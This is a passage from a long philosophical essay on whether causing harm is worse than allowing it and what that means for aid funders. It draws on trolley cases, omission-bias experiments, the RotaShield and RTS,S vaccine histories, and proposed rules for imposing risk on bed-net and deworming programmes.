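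Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, attacked the judgements themselves. In one of his cases, an empty trolley will kill six people unless a bystander acts. She can switch it to a track where it will kill three, or stop it by sending in another trolley, which will kill the two people on board that one. She can also use a remote control to roll a heavy man on skates into its path, which will kill only him. Unger found that most people who consider all these options approve of using the skater, but most think using him is wrong when the only alternative is letting the six die. Unger thought the extra options could not make a wrong act right, so he concluded that the usual objection to killing one person to save more is a kind of illusion.

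Kamm replied that extra options sometimes do change what is permissible. Suppose a bystander may switch a tram onto a track where it will kill a man. If she could instead stop it by pushing the same man against it, so that he lost his legs but lived, she may push him, because he is better off that way. Pushing him would have been wrong if it had been her only way to stop the tram. The example shows that a judgement can change with the options without being an illusion, but it does not justify using Unger's skater, who would be safe under every other option. People who approve of using the skater may simply be choosing the option with the fewest deaths, so their judgement about the case with more options may be the unreliable one.

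### What follows for aid

If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, refusing to fund a programme that would prevent 2,000 deaths is as bad as causing 2,000 deaths, other things being equal. Other things often aren't equal, because a minister who turns the programme down rarely wants anyone to die, may not know how many will, and may spend the money on saving other people. Rachels claimed only that letting people die is not in itself any better than killing them.

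Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, refusing to give may still be wrong. Foot thought there is "surely something wrong with us" for letting people in poor countries starve, although she considered it absurd to equate this with sending them poisoned food. Rachels imagined a man with a spare sandwich who goes on reading while a starving child dies in the same room. Anyone would call him a monster, including people who think that killing the child would have been worse. Rachels presented the story as evidence that letting someone die is much worse than we assume, not as proof that it is as bad as killing. Singer's argument does not depend on the two being equally bad either, since it concerns what people ought to prevent when they can do so with little sacrifice.

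How much worse doing harm is may therefore matter more to a funder than whether it is worse at all. Suppose a donor insists on ten deaths prevented for every death caused, and counts the fishing deaths as caused. She could still fund bed nets, which prevent about 460 deaths for each one that fishing with them is likely to cause. But she could not fund them in a known hot spot of net fishing, where the ratio is about four to one. (A constraint need not work as a fixed ratio, and it may also matter whether the victims can be identified in advance.)

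### Whether rich countries already harm the poor

The philosopher Thomas Pogge accepts that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, and uses this to argue for far more redistribution. According to Satz (2005), in *What do we owe the global poor?*, the main claim of Pogge's book *World Poverty and Human Rights* is that rich countries must help to end world poverty because they have contributed significantly to it. Pogge blames, among other things, international rules that recognise whoever holds power in a country as entitled to sell its oil and borrow in its name, which lets dictators keep the money and leave their people with the debt. If he is right, aid is partly compensation, and a rich government that refuses it is failing to make up for harm it helped to cause.

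Satz criticises both the claim that responsibility for poverty depends on having caused it and the attempt to base every duty to the poor on not harming them. It is hard to establish that international rules cause poverty, because poverty also has local causes, such as wars and bad governments. Whether the rules make the poor worse off also depends on the comparison. Child deaths have fallen enormously under the present rules, so the poor are not worse off than their great-grandparents were. They are probably worse off than they would be under fairer rules, but failing to adopt fairer rules seems more like failing to help than doing harm, unless the poor already have a right to such rules. Pogge can answer that rich governments are not bystanders, because they write and enforce the existing rules.

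If every duty rested on not harming others, someone ruined by an earthquake would have no claim to help. Pogge separately argues that any reasonable moral theory gives us some obligation to the very poor, whatever the causes of their poverty.

Treating aid as compensation would also change who receives it. Funders who maximise net benefit may choose a country that rich governments have hardly harmed, whereas compensation would go to the people whom the rules have hurt, even if saving a life among them costs twice as much.

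## How people judge harm from action and harm from inaction

Much of the debate about doing and allowing harm depends on reactions to invented cases, such as the driver who may not run over a trapped man. Psychologists have been measuring such reactions since about 1990. They use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from an omission. The word "bias" implies that the tendency is a mistake, which some philosophers dispute.

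### How much vaccine risk people accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked about twenty people to imagine a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely but sometimes kills the child. Each person marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept 9. The average answer was 5.5, and it was 5.75 when people were asked about supporting a law requiring the vaccine. If the vaccine killed 6 in 10,000, a government that followed the average answer would reject it, and 400 more children in every million would die.

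It is less clear how many people are reluctant. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias, but in *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) wrote of the same research that most subjects had answered well below 9 and that some would accept no risk at all. In a follow-up with 22 people, six accepted 9 or 10 in both versions of the question and seven gave the same answer below 9 in both, so somewhere between a third and three-quarters were reluctant.

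The researchers also changed details of the story without changing the flu's death rate.

| What people learned about the vaccine | Average highest acceptable death rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| It prevents the flu but its side effects may kill | 5.5 |
| Only 100 children in 10,000 are vulnerable to the side effects, and no test can identify them | 4.4 |
| The same, and the cause is a chemical in those children's bodies | 3.2 |
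| It has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children die of flu | 7.1 |

The last version is the only one in which the vaccine kills nobody, so the gap between 7.1 and 5.5 is the best measure of how much people mind causing a death. That gap accounts for a third to a half of their reluctance, depending on whether 10 or 9 is the right answer. The rest must have other sources, such as a general dislike of imperfect vaccines. People's answers to the second and third versions are harder to defend, because learning about a vulnerable group that nobody can identify made them less willing to vaccinate, even though the existence of such a group doesn't change any child's chances.

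In another experiment, 40 people learned how many children the vaccine would kill and said how deadly the flu would have to be before they would use it. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 flu deaths in 100,000, or 258 for each vaccine death. The first experiment implied a ratio of less than two to one, though a few extreme answers may have raised the average in this one. Surveys can therefore give very different answers about how many lives must be saved to justify causing one death.

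Omission bias seems to affect real choices too. MPR News' *Psychological biases play a part in vaccination decisions* (2015) reports a survey in which parents who objected to the whooping cough vaccine would accept an average of 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from an imaginary flu vaccine, compared with 5.4 among other parents. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which adults who showed the bias on paper were less likely to accept a free flu vaccine. Neither result proves that the bias caused the refusals, since someone who distrusts vaccines will probably also refuse an imaginary one.

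Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether these studies show either an omission or a bias. One complaint is that balancing probabilities confuses people, and that a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test. But confusion about the scale can't explain the whole result, because people gave higher answers on the same scale when the vaccine merely failed.

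### Action, intention and touch

Other experiments compare harm from action and inaction without using vaccines or probabilities. In one, a tennis player called John is at a restaurant with an opponent he knows is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, he is about to recommend it when his opponent orders it anyway, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and nobody thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

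Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending. Participants still rated John's behaviour as more immoral when he spoke, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, which combines 21 samples, found an average effect of the same size, 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. At 0.45, a randomly chosen person judging the action would be harsher than one judging the omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions, so people may condemn harmful actions more than they avoid them.

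Jamison and colleagues also found that people thought John caused the harm to a greater extent, and intended it more, when he spoke. He has the same plan in both endings, so some of the extra blame may come from a mistaken impression of his motives. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acting and not acting also affects non-moral judgements, which seem to produce the difference in moral judgements.

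Harmful actions often differ from harmful omissions in other ways too. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles separately: that harm is worse when it comes from an action, when someone intends it as a means to a goal, and when it involves touching the victim. People's judgements followed all three. When asked to explain their judgements, they generally cited action and touch but not whether the harm was a means or a side effect. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (2017), which combines 101 studies with 24,058 participants, finds that this last distinction has only a small effect, and some studies failed to reproduce it when there was no physical contact.

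Aid workers seldom intend the harms their programmes cause, and many of those harms, such as a fall in fish catches, involve no physical contact. People might therefore tolerate them more readily than deaths from injections, even if the number of deaths were the same.

### Judging people who help

People may judge someone who helps a cause imperfectly more harshly than someone who gives nothing, because the person who gives nothing has not acted. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), a blog post, describes but does not endorse the idea that anyone who notices a problem or gets involved in it can be blamed for it, even if they make it slightly better.

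Experiments have found something similar when helpers have selfish motives. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, asked 501 Americans about a shop owner who wants publicity. Some read that he had given several million dollars to a children's hospital, others that he had spent the money on advertising. On a nine-point scale, the donor scored 5.3 and the advertiser 6.8, although only the donor had helped any children. When people also read a reminder of what the owner could have done instead, the ranking reversed, with the donor scoring 6.6 and the advertiser 5.6.

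*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people reserve praise for help that requires a sacrifice, and resent those who seem to claim praise without making one. In the paper's first experiment, a man volunteers at a homeless shelter only to impress the woman who runs it. People rated him 4.6, compared with 5.3 for a man who did the same at a coffee shop. When the volunteer told the woman his motive beforehand, both men scored 5.1.

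Neither study involved a charity whose work hurt people, so they don't show that a donor whose money attracted bandits would look worse than someone who gave nothing. But the reminder in the first study makes people compare the gift with the alternative. In the second study, openness removed the penalty. This gives charities some reason to hope that admitting side effects would not ruin them, though Hafenbrädl tested admissions of selfishness.

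People judge donors much less harshly for failing to do good than for causing harm. In *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?*, Caviola and Schubert (2020) found that participants mostly did not think it wrong to choose a less effective charity, except when nobody else could help or when the better option left no one worse off. A funder worried about its reputation therefore has a reason to choose a weak but harmless programme over a much better one that visibly harms a few people.

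### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and before vaccines it killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, most of them young children in poor countries. On 31 August 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, and American health authorities recommended it for all infants. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Officials suspended vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* gives a final count of 101 confirmed cases and no deaths.

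*Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* puts the risk of intussusception from the rotavirus vaccine at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. The United States has about four million births a year, so vaccinating every baby would have caused roughly 400 cases. Rotavirus killed 20 to 60 American children a year. If one in a hundred cases of intussusception were fatal, the vaccine would have caused about four deaths a year and prevented perhaps 16 to 48. Even in the United States, then, withdrawing the vaccine probably led to some additional deaths, though keeping it would have caused several hundred bowel emergencies a year in healthy babies. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* calls the American withdrawal prudent.

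The same article argues that failing to test and use the vaccine in poorer countries may have led to millions of deaths. About 130 million babies were born worldwide each year, so rotavirus killed between 27 and 46 of every 10,000. A later vaccine prevented roughly half of severe rotavirus illness in India. If RotaShield had prevented half of rotavirus deaths, it would have saved 14 to 23 children per 10,000 vaccinated and caused one bowel obstruction. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age* reports death rates of up to 25% for this condition in developing countries. Even if every case had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved at least 14 children for each one it killed.

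The claim that the vaccine would have saved millions of lives depends on generous assumptions. At the same effectiveness, vaccinating every child would have saved about 176,000 to 296,000 lives a year, or 1.8 to 3 million over a decade. But new vaccines take years to spread, and this one would first have needed testing in poor countries. If it had reached a third of children on average, it would have saved 600,000 to a million lives over the decade.

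The average person in Ritov and Baron's first experiment would have accepted RotaShield in a poor country, since the disease was far more than twice as deadly as the vaccine. Their aversion to causing harm therefore cannot explain why nobody used it. Incentives are a more likely explanation. Ritov and Baron point out that courts hold manufacturers liable for injuries from their vaccines but not for diseases they could have prevented by making a new one. In 1987 the only American maker of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine was setting aside 70% of the price for lawsuits. Health ministers faced a similar imbalance, because voters could blame them more easily for bowel obstructions after a vaccination campaign than for diarrhoea that had always been common.

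There was also a serious case for caution. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that the trials before approval were not designed to measure this risk, although a few cases had occurred and the package insert mentioned them. In 1999 nobody knew how common the reaction would be in Africa or Asia, or how well the vaccine would work there. Parents might also have asked why a vaccine that Americans had rejected was good enough for their children, and stopped trusting other vaccines.

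The risk of losing parents' trust can also be measured in lives. According to GiveWell's figures for northern Nigeria, routine vaccination prevents 150 to 400 deaths per 10,000 children. A scare over RotaShield would have cancelled that vaccine's benefit if it had led between 4% and 15% of parents to refuse every vaccine. Losses of that size are possible, but they were more a reason to begin with a closely monitored trial, in which parents knew the risk and could refuse, than a reason not to use the vaccine at all.

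By 2006 two replacements for RotaShield had reached the market, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* estimates that these vaccines cause one extra case of intussusception per 46,000 children, and that vaccination in 135 countries would prevent 74,000 rotavirus deaths and cause 201 deaths from intussusception. At RotaShield's rate of one case in 10,000, it would have caused about 925. The difference is about 1% of the rotavirus deaths prevented. If RotaShield prevented as many of these deaths as its replacements, it would therefore take about a century of using a safer vaccine to make up for the deaths caused by each year spent waiting for it.

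### The malaria vaccine pilots

RTS,S was the first licensed malaria vaccine. In its final trial, four doses given to children aged five months or older cut malaria cases by 39% and severe malaria by 29% over four years. The researchers also noticed three possible harms, which regulators call safety signals. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* describes them. There were about 3,000 children in each of three groups, two of which received the vaccine:

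- Meningitis occurred in 11 and 10 children in the vaccinated groups and in one child in the control group.
- Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, occurred in 19 and 24 vaccinated children and 10 controls.
- Among girls of all ages in the trial, 2.4% of those vaccinated died, compared with 1.3% of the controls.

If the vaccine had no effect on meningitis, a split as lopsided as 21 to 1 would occur in only about one trial in 600. But researchers who check dozens of outcomes will see such flukes more often. The cases didn't cluster in the days after vaccination, and pooled results from earlier trials showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked at cerebral malaria and at deaths by sex only after the trial, which makes a chance finding more likely.

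European regulators gave the RTS,S malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, and later that year the World Health Organization recommended pilot programmes before any wider use. Its later framework for the decision on wider use gave priority to establishing safety and evidence of impact. Malawi and Ghana began giving pilot doses in April 2019, and Kenya followed in September. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The three countries divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each and randomly chose which would start vaccinating at once and which later.

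By April 2021 more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose, and none of the three safety signals had reappeared. Admissions for meningitis were 37% lower in the vaccine areas, with a plausible range from 78% lower to 79% higher. Cerebral malaria was 3% more common, a difference well within chance, and the vaccine affected deaths among girls and boys about equally. Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32%, and deaths from all causes except injury fell by 9%. *Sustained efficacy of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine over 50 months of follow-up* reports a 13% reduction in deaths after four years. The WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, and by March 2026 25 countries had introduced a malaria vaccine, according to *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction*.

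Children also died because of the delay, though how many depends on how fast countries could have obtained the vaccine. Malaria killed about 272,000 children under five in 2018. If a full rollout had cut these deaths by 32%, the same as the reduction in severe cases, it would have saved about 87,000 children a year, or 520,000 over the six years between the European opinion and the WHO recommendation. Supplies were still far short of demand after 2021, so a rollout that reached a tenth as many children is more realistic, and it would have saved about 50,000.

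Caution made more sense here than it did with RotaShield, even for someone who counts only lives. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 children in an area would die without the vaccine, and that it prevents 13% of those deaths, or 6.5 per 1,000. The trial's figures for girls, taken literally, meant 11 extra deaths per 1,000. Vaccinating a girl was the better bet only if the chance that the signal was real was below about 37%. The evidence was weak enough that an official could reasonably have put the chance lower, but the pilots showed whether the signal was real while protecting hundreds of thousands of children. The three and a half years between the WHO's advice and the first dose are harder to justify.

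The pilots had a problem with consent, however. Parents could refuse the vaccine, which came through ordinary clinics, but nobody asked them to enrol in a study. In 2020 some bioethicists objected that the pilots were research, and that parents should have been told about the safety signals and asked for explicit consent. The WHO regarded the vaccinations as a routine introduction for which consent was implied. The burden of asking for explicit consent would have been small compared with the deaths at stake, so one can accept this objection and still argue that starting earlier would have had a net benefit.

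### Whether a bias has no authority

Ritov and Baron think omission bias comes from applying a good rule to cases it doesn't fit. As Rachels also observed, people who harm others by acting usually have worse motives. They are also more likely to know what they are doing, so it makes sense to blame them more. But when a decision maker knows the consequences of both options and wishes nobody ill, neither reason applies, and Ritov and Baron think the preference for omission should disappear.

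Ritov and Baron also argue that the preference is wrong, by the same reasoning that favoured driving on in Rescue II. If someone must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who they are, everyone is safer if he acts and so would want him to. A principle that requires him to do nothing leads to more deaths and needs a strong defence. They think the available defences rely on intuitions about cases, but the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute. A decision maker might feel worse about killing five than about letting ten die, but he is not the one who dies, so they call giving weight to his regret "a kind of selfishness".

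One reply is that finding the cause of a judgement doesn't show the judgement is false. Psychologists could explain how children learn to count without casting doubt on arithmetic. An explanation undermines a judgement when it shows that people would make the judgement whether or not it was true. Cushman and Young's results can support either side. If people condemn harmful actions because they see them as causes of harm, their moral judgement rests on something that plausibly matters. But if they also see the tennis player as intending more harm when he speaks, though his plan is the same, their judgement rests partly on an error.

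The word "bias" also assumes a standard. Baron and Ritov define it as a failure to decide in ways that best achieve people's "goals concerning outcomes". A person who also has the goal of not killing anyone does not fail by that standard when she refuses to kill five, because her goal isn't only about outcomes. *Nudging Immunity* uses the psychologists' term but says that the tendencies behind it "are not necessarily irrational" and that people might still have them after careful thought. Ritov and Baron are also open to the accusation of relying on intuition, since the idea that one should do what everybody would have wanted beforehand is itself an intuition, though an attractive one.

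The experiments do discredit some reactions, such as the extra wariness about a vulnerable group that nobody can identify. But vaccination is an odd test of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because the same child faces both risks. Quinn's defence of the distinction concerns people whose bodies would be sacrificed for someone else's benefit, whereas the vaccine makes the child more likely to live. A parent who refuses a vaccine that halves the child's risk of dying is therefore probably making a mistake, even if doing harm is worse than allowing it. That mistake is not evidence against the judgement about the man trapped on the road, because he gains nothing when the driver runs him over to save five strangers.

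## When benefits to some justify risks to others

The imaginary vaccine in Ritov and Baron's survey endangered the same child it protected, but aid can also endanger people who get nothing from it. Leif Wenar made this risk central to his case against Singer long before his article in WIRED. In *Poverty is No Pond*, Wenar (2010) argued that anyone deciding whether to give needs an answer to what he called the Donor's Question: how will each dollar given, or each hour spent campaigning, affect the long-term well-being of people in other countries?

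Wenar thought donors could not get a reasonable answer, even about bed nets. GiveWell estimated at the time that PSI, a charity that sold subsidised nets, saved a life for about $820. Wenar pointed out that this figure was based only on the number of nets, the chance that people used them, the chance that a net in use saved a life, and the budget. It left out whether another funder would have paid for the nets anyway, how much money corrupt officials might take, and whether people in a country such as Madagascar might demand more from their own health ministry if foreigners stayed away. GiveWell now adjusts for other funders, but nobody has a good estimate of the political effect.

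Wenar concluded that giving is less like wading into a pond than like paying a stranger who might, with helpers paid by other donors, rescue several children from drowning in a lake. The rescuers can apparently reach the water only by shoving through a packed rave on a pier without railings. He didn't tell donors to keep their money, and he criticised people who use uncertainty as an excuse for selfishness. He objected that Singer's principle leaves out the people on the pier. Singer's broad definition of "sacrificing" does cover harm to others, as Wenar acknowledged in a footnote, but it doesn't specify how much harm is too much.

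Most people would want to know more before deciding about the pier, such as how many children are drowning and how likely a dancer is to fall in. It also seems to matter whether the dancers' own children are in the lake, whether the rescuers do the shoving themselves, and whether anyone has warned the crowd.

### Rights and small risks

One reply to Wenar is that most side effects of aid violate nobody's rights. The philosopher Nick Beckstead conceded that aid to regions overrun by corrupt warlords might involve harms that a moral constraint forbids, but he saw no such problem in helping to run a deworming programme in India. The programme might draw workers away from private firms, create bad incentives or replace some government spending. Beckstead thought a funder should weigh these losses against the gains, but that none of them wronged anyone. Pummer quoted this reply with approval in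 *Risky Giving*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog.

The reply is convincing for a shopkeeper who sells fewer bed nets, since he has no right to his customers. It is less convincing for the Ugandan villages where infant deaths seem to have risen after a charity hired the government's volunteer. Perhaps no mother there had a right to the volunteer's visits, but a harm that large still needs to be justified.

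Pummer also argued that benefits to some people can justify imposing small risks on others. Suppose a parent drives six hours to Disneyland to give her nine-year-old son a fun weekend, and takes her baby daughter, who is too young to enjoy it. The baby could die in a crash, yet most people think the parent violates no moral constraint. Pummer guessed that a $50 gift to a deworming charity, enough at the time to treat 100 children, imposes a similarly small risk of economic harm on poor people. If a weekend of fun can justify such a risk, major health benefits for many children presumably can too. A rule against imposing any risk would forbid even blinking, since anything we do might have some remote, unforeseeable effect.

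The parent, however, has authority over her daughter that a donor does not have over strangers. The other people on the road are a better comparison, because she endangers them without having authority over them. But most of them also drive or ride in cars, and over a lifetime they gain from a practice that lets everyone impose small risks on everyone else. The dancers on the pier, by contrast, may gain nothing from the rescue.

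### Rules for imposing risk

Anyone who accepts that some risks are permissible needs a way to decide which. Let B be the expected benefit of a programme and H the expected harm, measured in the same units. Three possible rules are:

- **Net benefit:** fund the programme if B > H.
- **Ratio:** fund it if B > k × H, where k is the amount of good needed to justify one unit of harm.
- **Cap:** never expose anyone to a risk above R, however large B is.

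Wenar described a version of the net-benefit rule and asked donors to consider whether they accept it. Pummer thinks people who believe in constraints should demand proportionally more good as the risks and possible harms grow. The ratio rule is a simple version of this requirement, with k equal to 1 for consequentialists and higher for everyone else.

GiveWell's estimate of the harm from fishing with bed nets shows where the rules disagree. The ratio of benefit to harm was 441 to 1 in a typical area (882 to 2) and 2.9 to 1 in a hot spot of net fishing (529 to 182). For the cap, the relevant number is the risk to each of the 165,000 young children a campaign covers. One extra death from malnutrition is a risk of 1 in 165,000, while 72 deaths is a risk of about 1 in 2,300. (GiveWell did not apply these rules to its estimate. The calculation is this text's own.)

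| Rule | Typical area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Fund | Fund |
| Ratio | Fund if k is below 441 | Fund if k is below 2.9 |
| Cap | Fund if R is at least 1 in 165,000 | Fund if R is at least 1 in 2,300 |

The rules therefore agree about both places when k is below 2.9. When k is between 2.9 and 441, the ratio rule forbids only the campaign in the hot spot, and above 441 it forbids both. The surveys about imaginary vaccines implied values of k from less than 2 to 258. The ratio rule allows a campaign in a typical area at all of those values, but allows one in a hot spot only at the lowest.

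Under the most pessimistic of the earlier figures, a campaign in a typical area still passes for any k below 25, but a campaign in a hot spot fails even the net-benefit rule.

The cap gives similar answers. On American roads a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so a six-hour trip has roughly a 1 in 230,000 chance of killing someone. The risk to a child in a typical area is not much higher. In a hot spot it is about 100 times higher. Most parents would not accept that risk for a weekend at Disneyland, but they might accept it for protection against malaria.

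The ratio rule also gives a donor a reason not to look for hot spots. If 0.3% of distributions go to hot spots and nobody knows which, the programme as a whole prevents about 350 deaths for each one it causes. A donor with a k of 10 can fund all of it, but once she learns where a hot spot is, she must leave it out. GiveWell's funding bar has the same effect, because a known hot spot would miss it. A donor who takes either rule seriously should therefore make a reasonable effort to find the hot spots, since otherwise she could satisfy the rule by staying ignorant.

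Pummer noticed that, oddly, the cap can forbid a gift but permit it in instalments. Suppose a donor's yearly gift would save 4,000 lives and impose a total risk of R, the level at which risks become impermissible. If she instead gave every three months, each gift would save 1,000 lives and impose a quarter of R. The cap permits each of the four small gifts but forbids the single large one, although the total effects are the same. Pummer did not think this refuted the cap. The ratio rule avoids the problem because splitting a gift reduces its benefit and harm in the same proportion.

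A defender of the cap could add up all the risks a donor imposes in a year, but a year is as arbitrary a unit as a gift, and the people at risk have no reason to care whether the risk comes from one donor or four. It makes more sense to limit each person's total risk from all donors. A large net campaign then passes as easily as a small one, because it covers more villages without raising the risk to each child. But the cap no longer limits the number of deaths. A programme that imposed a risk of 1 in 165,000 on 165 million children would kill about 1,000 of them, so anyone who cares how many people aid kills also needs the ratio rule or the net-benefit rule.

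### Whether the people at risk also gain

Pummer's later essay *Risky Giving* compares two imaginary cases. In both, a hundred people have an illness that each has only a 20% chance of surviving, and the only way to treat them is to put a drug in the water supply.

- In Risks to the Ill, nobody else drinks the water. The drug would raise each patient's chance of survival to 90%, but it also has a 10% chance of killing them through liver damage. Pummer puts their overall chance at 80%.
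- In Risks to the Healthy, the drug raises each patient's chance to 90% and has no side effects on them. But a hundred healthy people also drink the water, and each has a 10% chance of dying from liver damage.

In both cases, about 80 people would die without the drug and about 20 would die with it. The net benefit is 60 lives, the ratio of benefit to harm is about 7 to 1, and the drug exposes some people to a 10% risk of death, so all three rules give the same result. Yet many people would put the drug in the water in the first case and hesitate in the second, because there the healthy people bear a risk and gain nothing.

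Pummer takes this distinction from the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, who separate balancing risks within one person from balancing them between persons. Balancing within one person is easier to justify, since each patient can see that the drug improves her own chances. Balancing between persons can still be permissible, but Pummer thinks the benefits must then be larger in proportion to the risk.

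This makes campaigns in hot spots look better than the ratio rule suggests. The 529 on the benefit side includes about 265 child deaths prevented, which lowers the risk of death for each of the 165,000 young children by about 1 in 620. Fishing raises it by about 1 in 2,300. A child whose family gets a net is therefore safer on balance, and her parents would have reason to want the campaign even if they knew about the fishing. But not all the children harmed would benefit from the nets. Nets in a hot spot provide the equivalent of about eight months of full protection, while GiveWell expects catches to stay low for five years, so some of the children who go short of food would be born after the nets had stopped working.

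Philosophers call a justification ex ante if it appeals to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post if it considers how those actually harmed end up. Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach with the example of a million children who will all die of a virus unless officials vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to save each child, and otherwise leaves the child unharmed.

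About 1,000 children will die if officials choose the second vaccine. Their complaint seems decisive ex post, because dying is much worse than limping, but ex ante the second vaccine may be the better choice for every child. Sophia Reibetanz had argued for the ex post view: if we know that a policy will harm someone, we should give that person's complaint its full weight, even though we cannot yet say who the person is. Applied strictly, this view would rule out many ordinary risks, including most driving for pleasure, because in a country full of drivers somebody is sure to die.

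The ex ante approach has trouble with a different case. Suppose that doctors could cure a disease only by performing fatal experiments on a few people chosen by lottery. Everyone's chance of survival might be higher with the lottery than without it, but few people think the experiments would be permissible. Frick answers that the policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the lottery has picked the victims, the doctors would have to force known people to die for others, which they could not justify to those people. A vaccination campaign has no such stage, because nobody knows in advance which children will have a bad reaction.

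This answer implies that information can change what is permissible without changing how many people die. If a test could identify in advance the thousand children for whom the second vaccine would fail, officials could no longer tell those children that it was a good bet. That seems right if officials can use the test to protect the children, but odd if they can't, since the same children would die with or without the test.

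Much health aid passes the ex ante test. A child who takes malaria medicine has better prospects than one who doesn't, even allowing for rare reactions. Aid less clearly improves the prospects of patients whose nurse leaves to work for a charity, or of families in remote Philippine villages who received no cash and faced higher food prices. Pummer argues that fighting malaria helps the economy of a whole region, so neighbours who bear some of the risk also gain. This answers the objection only if each neighbour's likely gain exceeds the likely loss, and nobody has measured that.

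### When someone else causes the harm

Barry and Øverland also argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm leaves out a third category, enabling harm. Woollard explains their view in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), though her own account treats some removals of a barrier as doing harm. If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill, she does harm, because an unbroken physical process connects her action to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, Barry and Øverland say she enables harm, because her action is relevant to the injury but no such process connects them. They think a person should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

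There is some evidence that people treat such cases differently. Everybody agrees that Sue does harm when she pushes the cart. When she removes the rock, philosophers disagree among themselves about whether she does harm, and so do members of the public. People are more likely to say she does harm if she knows Bill will be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone.

Woollard accepts that enabling is a useful idea but doubts that it can be defined by physical processes. Sending money through a bank doesn't physically push anything, yet it can be part of an unbroken sequence leading to harm. This matters for aid because donors mostly send money. A better test may be whether another person's free choice comes between the money and the injury.

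The bandit who killed two people while looking for New Incentives' cash made such a choice. Barry's reply to his critics, *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), argues that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a particularly bad way of contributing to it, as when a rich country sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise his people. New Incentives' cash, by contrast, gave the bandit a reason to attack but did not arm him or make killing any easier.

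The charity may still owe the victims more than a bystander would. On Barry and Øverland's view, it matters whether someone "gives rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine if that person had not been there. If the bandit would not otherwise have attacked anyone, the charity gave rise to cost by having cash there. That would give it a stronger duty to guard the money, keep less of it in one place and compensate the families, but it wouldn't show that the programme should stop. A funder could include this in the ratio rule by using a lower k for harm it enables than for harm it does.

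The harm from fishing with bed nets also depends on other people's choices, but a hungry family that fishes with a net is not committing a crime like murder. Since funders know that some families will do this, they can't shift responsibility to those families as easily as they can to a bandit.

### Consent and accountability

A risk is easier to justify to people who have agreed to it. Pummer points out that if the patients in Risks to the Ill preferred not to have the drug, giving it to them would seem disrespectful even if it improved their chances. But he denies that a single objector among the hundred could block its use, since nearly every public policy affects someone who would rather not be affected.

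People can individually consent to some risks of aid but not to others. A family can refuse a net or a vaccine, but families on Lake Tanganyika can't refuse the effect of other people's nets on their fish. A funder there can get at most some kind of collective agreement. The Zambian leaders came close to giving it when they blamed net fishing for smaller catches but wanted the distributions to continue, although leaders don't speak for every family.

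People who have not been consulted can also resist aid in ways that cause harm. In 2008, parents in the Morogoro region of Tanzania rioted at schools that had given their children deworming tablets, after rumours spread that the tablets were harmful. The authorities suspended the campaign there. The tablets are generally safe, and the campaign would probably have been justified under all three rules. But parents who don't know what their children are swallowing, or why foreigners are paying for it, have a reasonable complaint even if the tablets do no harm. A funder who ignores that complaint may also achieve less, because children go untreated while a campaign is suspended.

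People harmed by an aid programme usually have nobody to complain to. Wenar calls aid charities "almost entirely unaccountable" for their effects. They don't depend on customers or voters, and their auditors check only the accounts. Governments that welcome the money seldom look closely at what it does, and agencies tend not to criticise one another. Pummer rightly replies that GiveWell's scrutiny gives some charities a reason to be careful, but it makes them answer to donors, not to the people at risk. Emergency aid has the same gap. *Do No Harm in refugee humanitarian aid*, a study of aid for Rohingya refugees, reports that aid agencies have no system for deciding who should answer for the harm they cause, or to whom.

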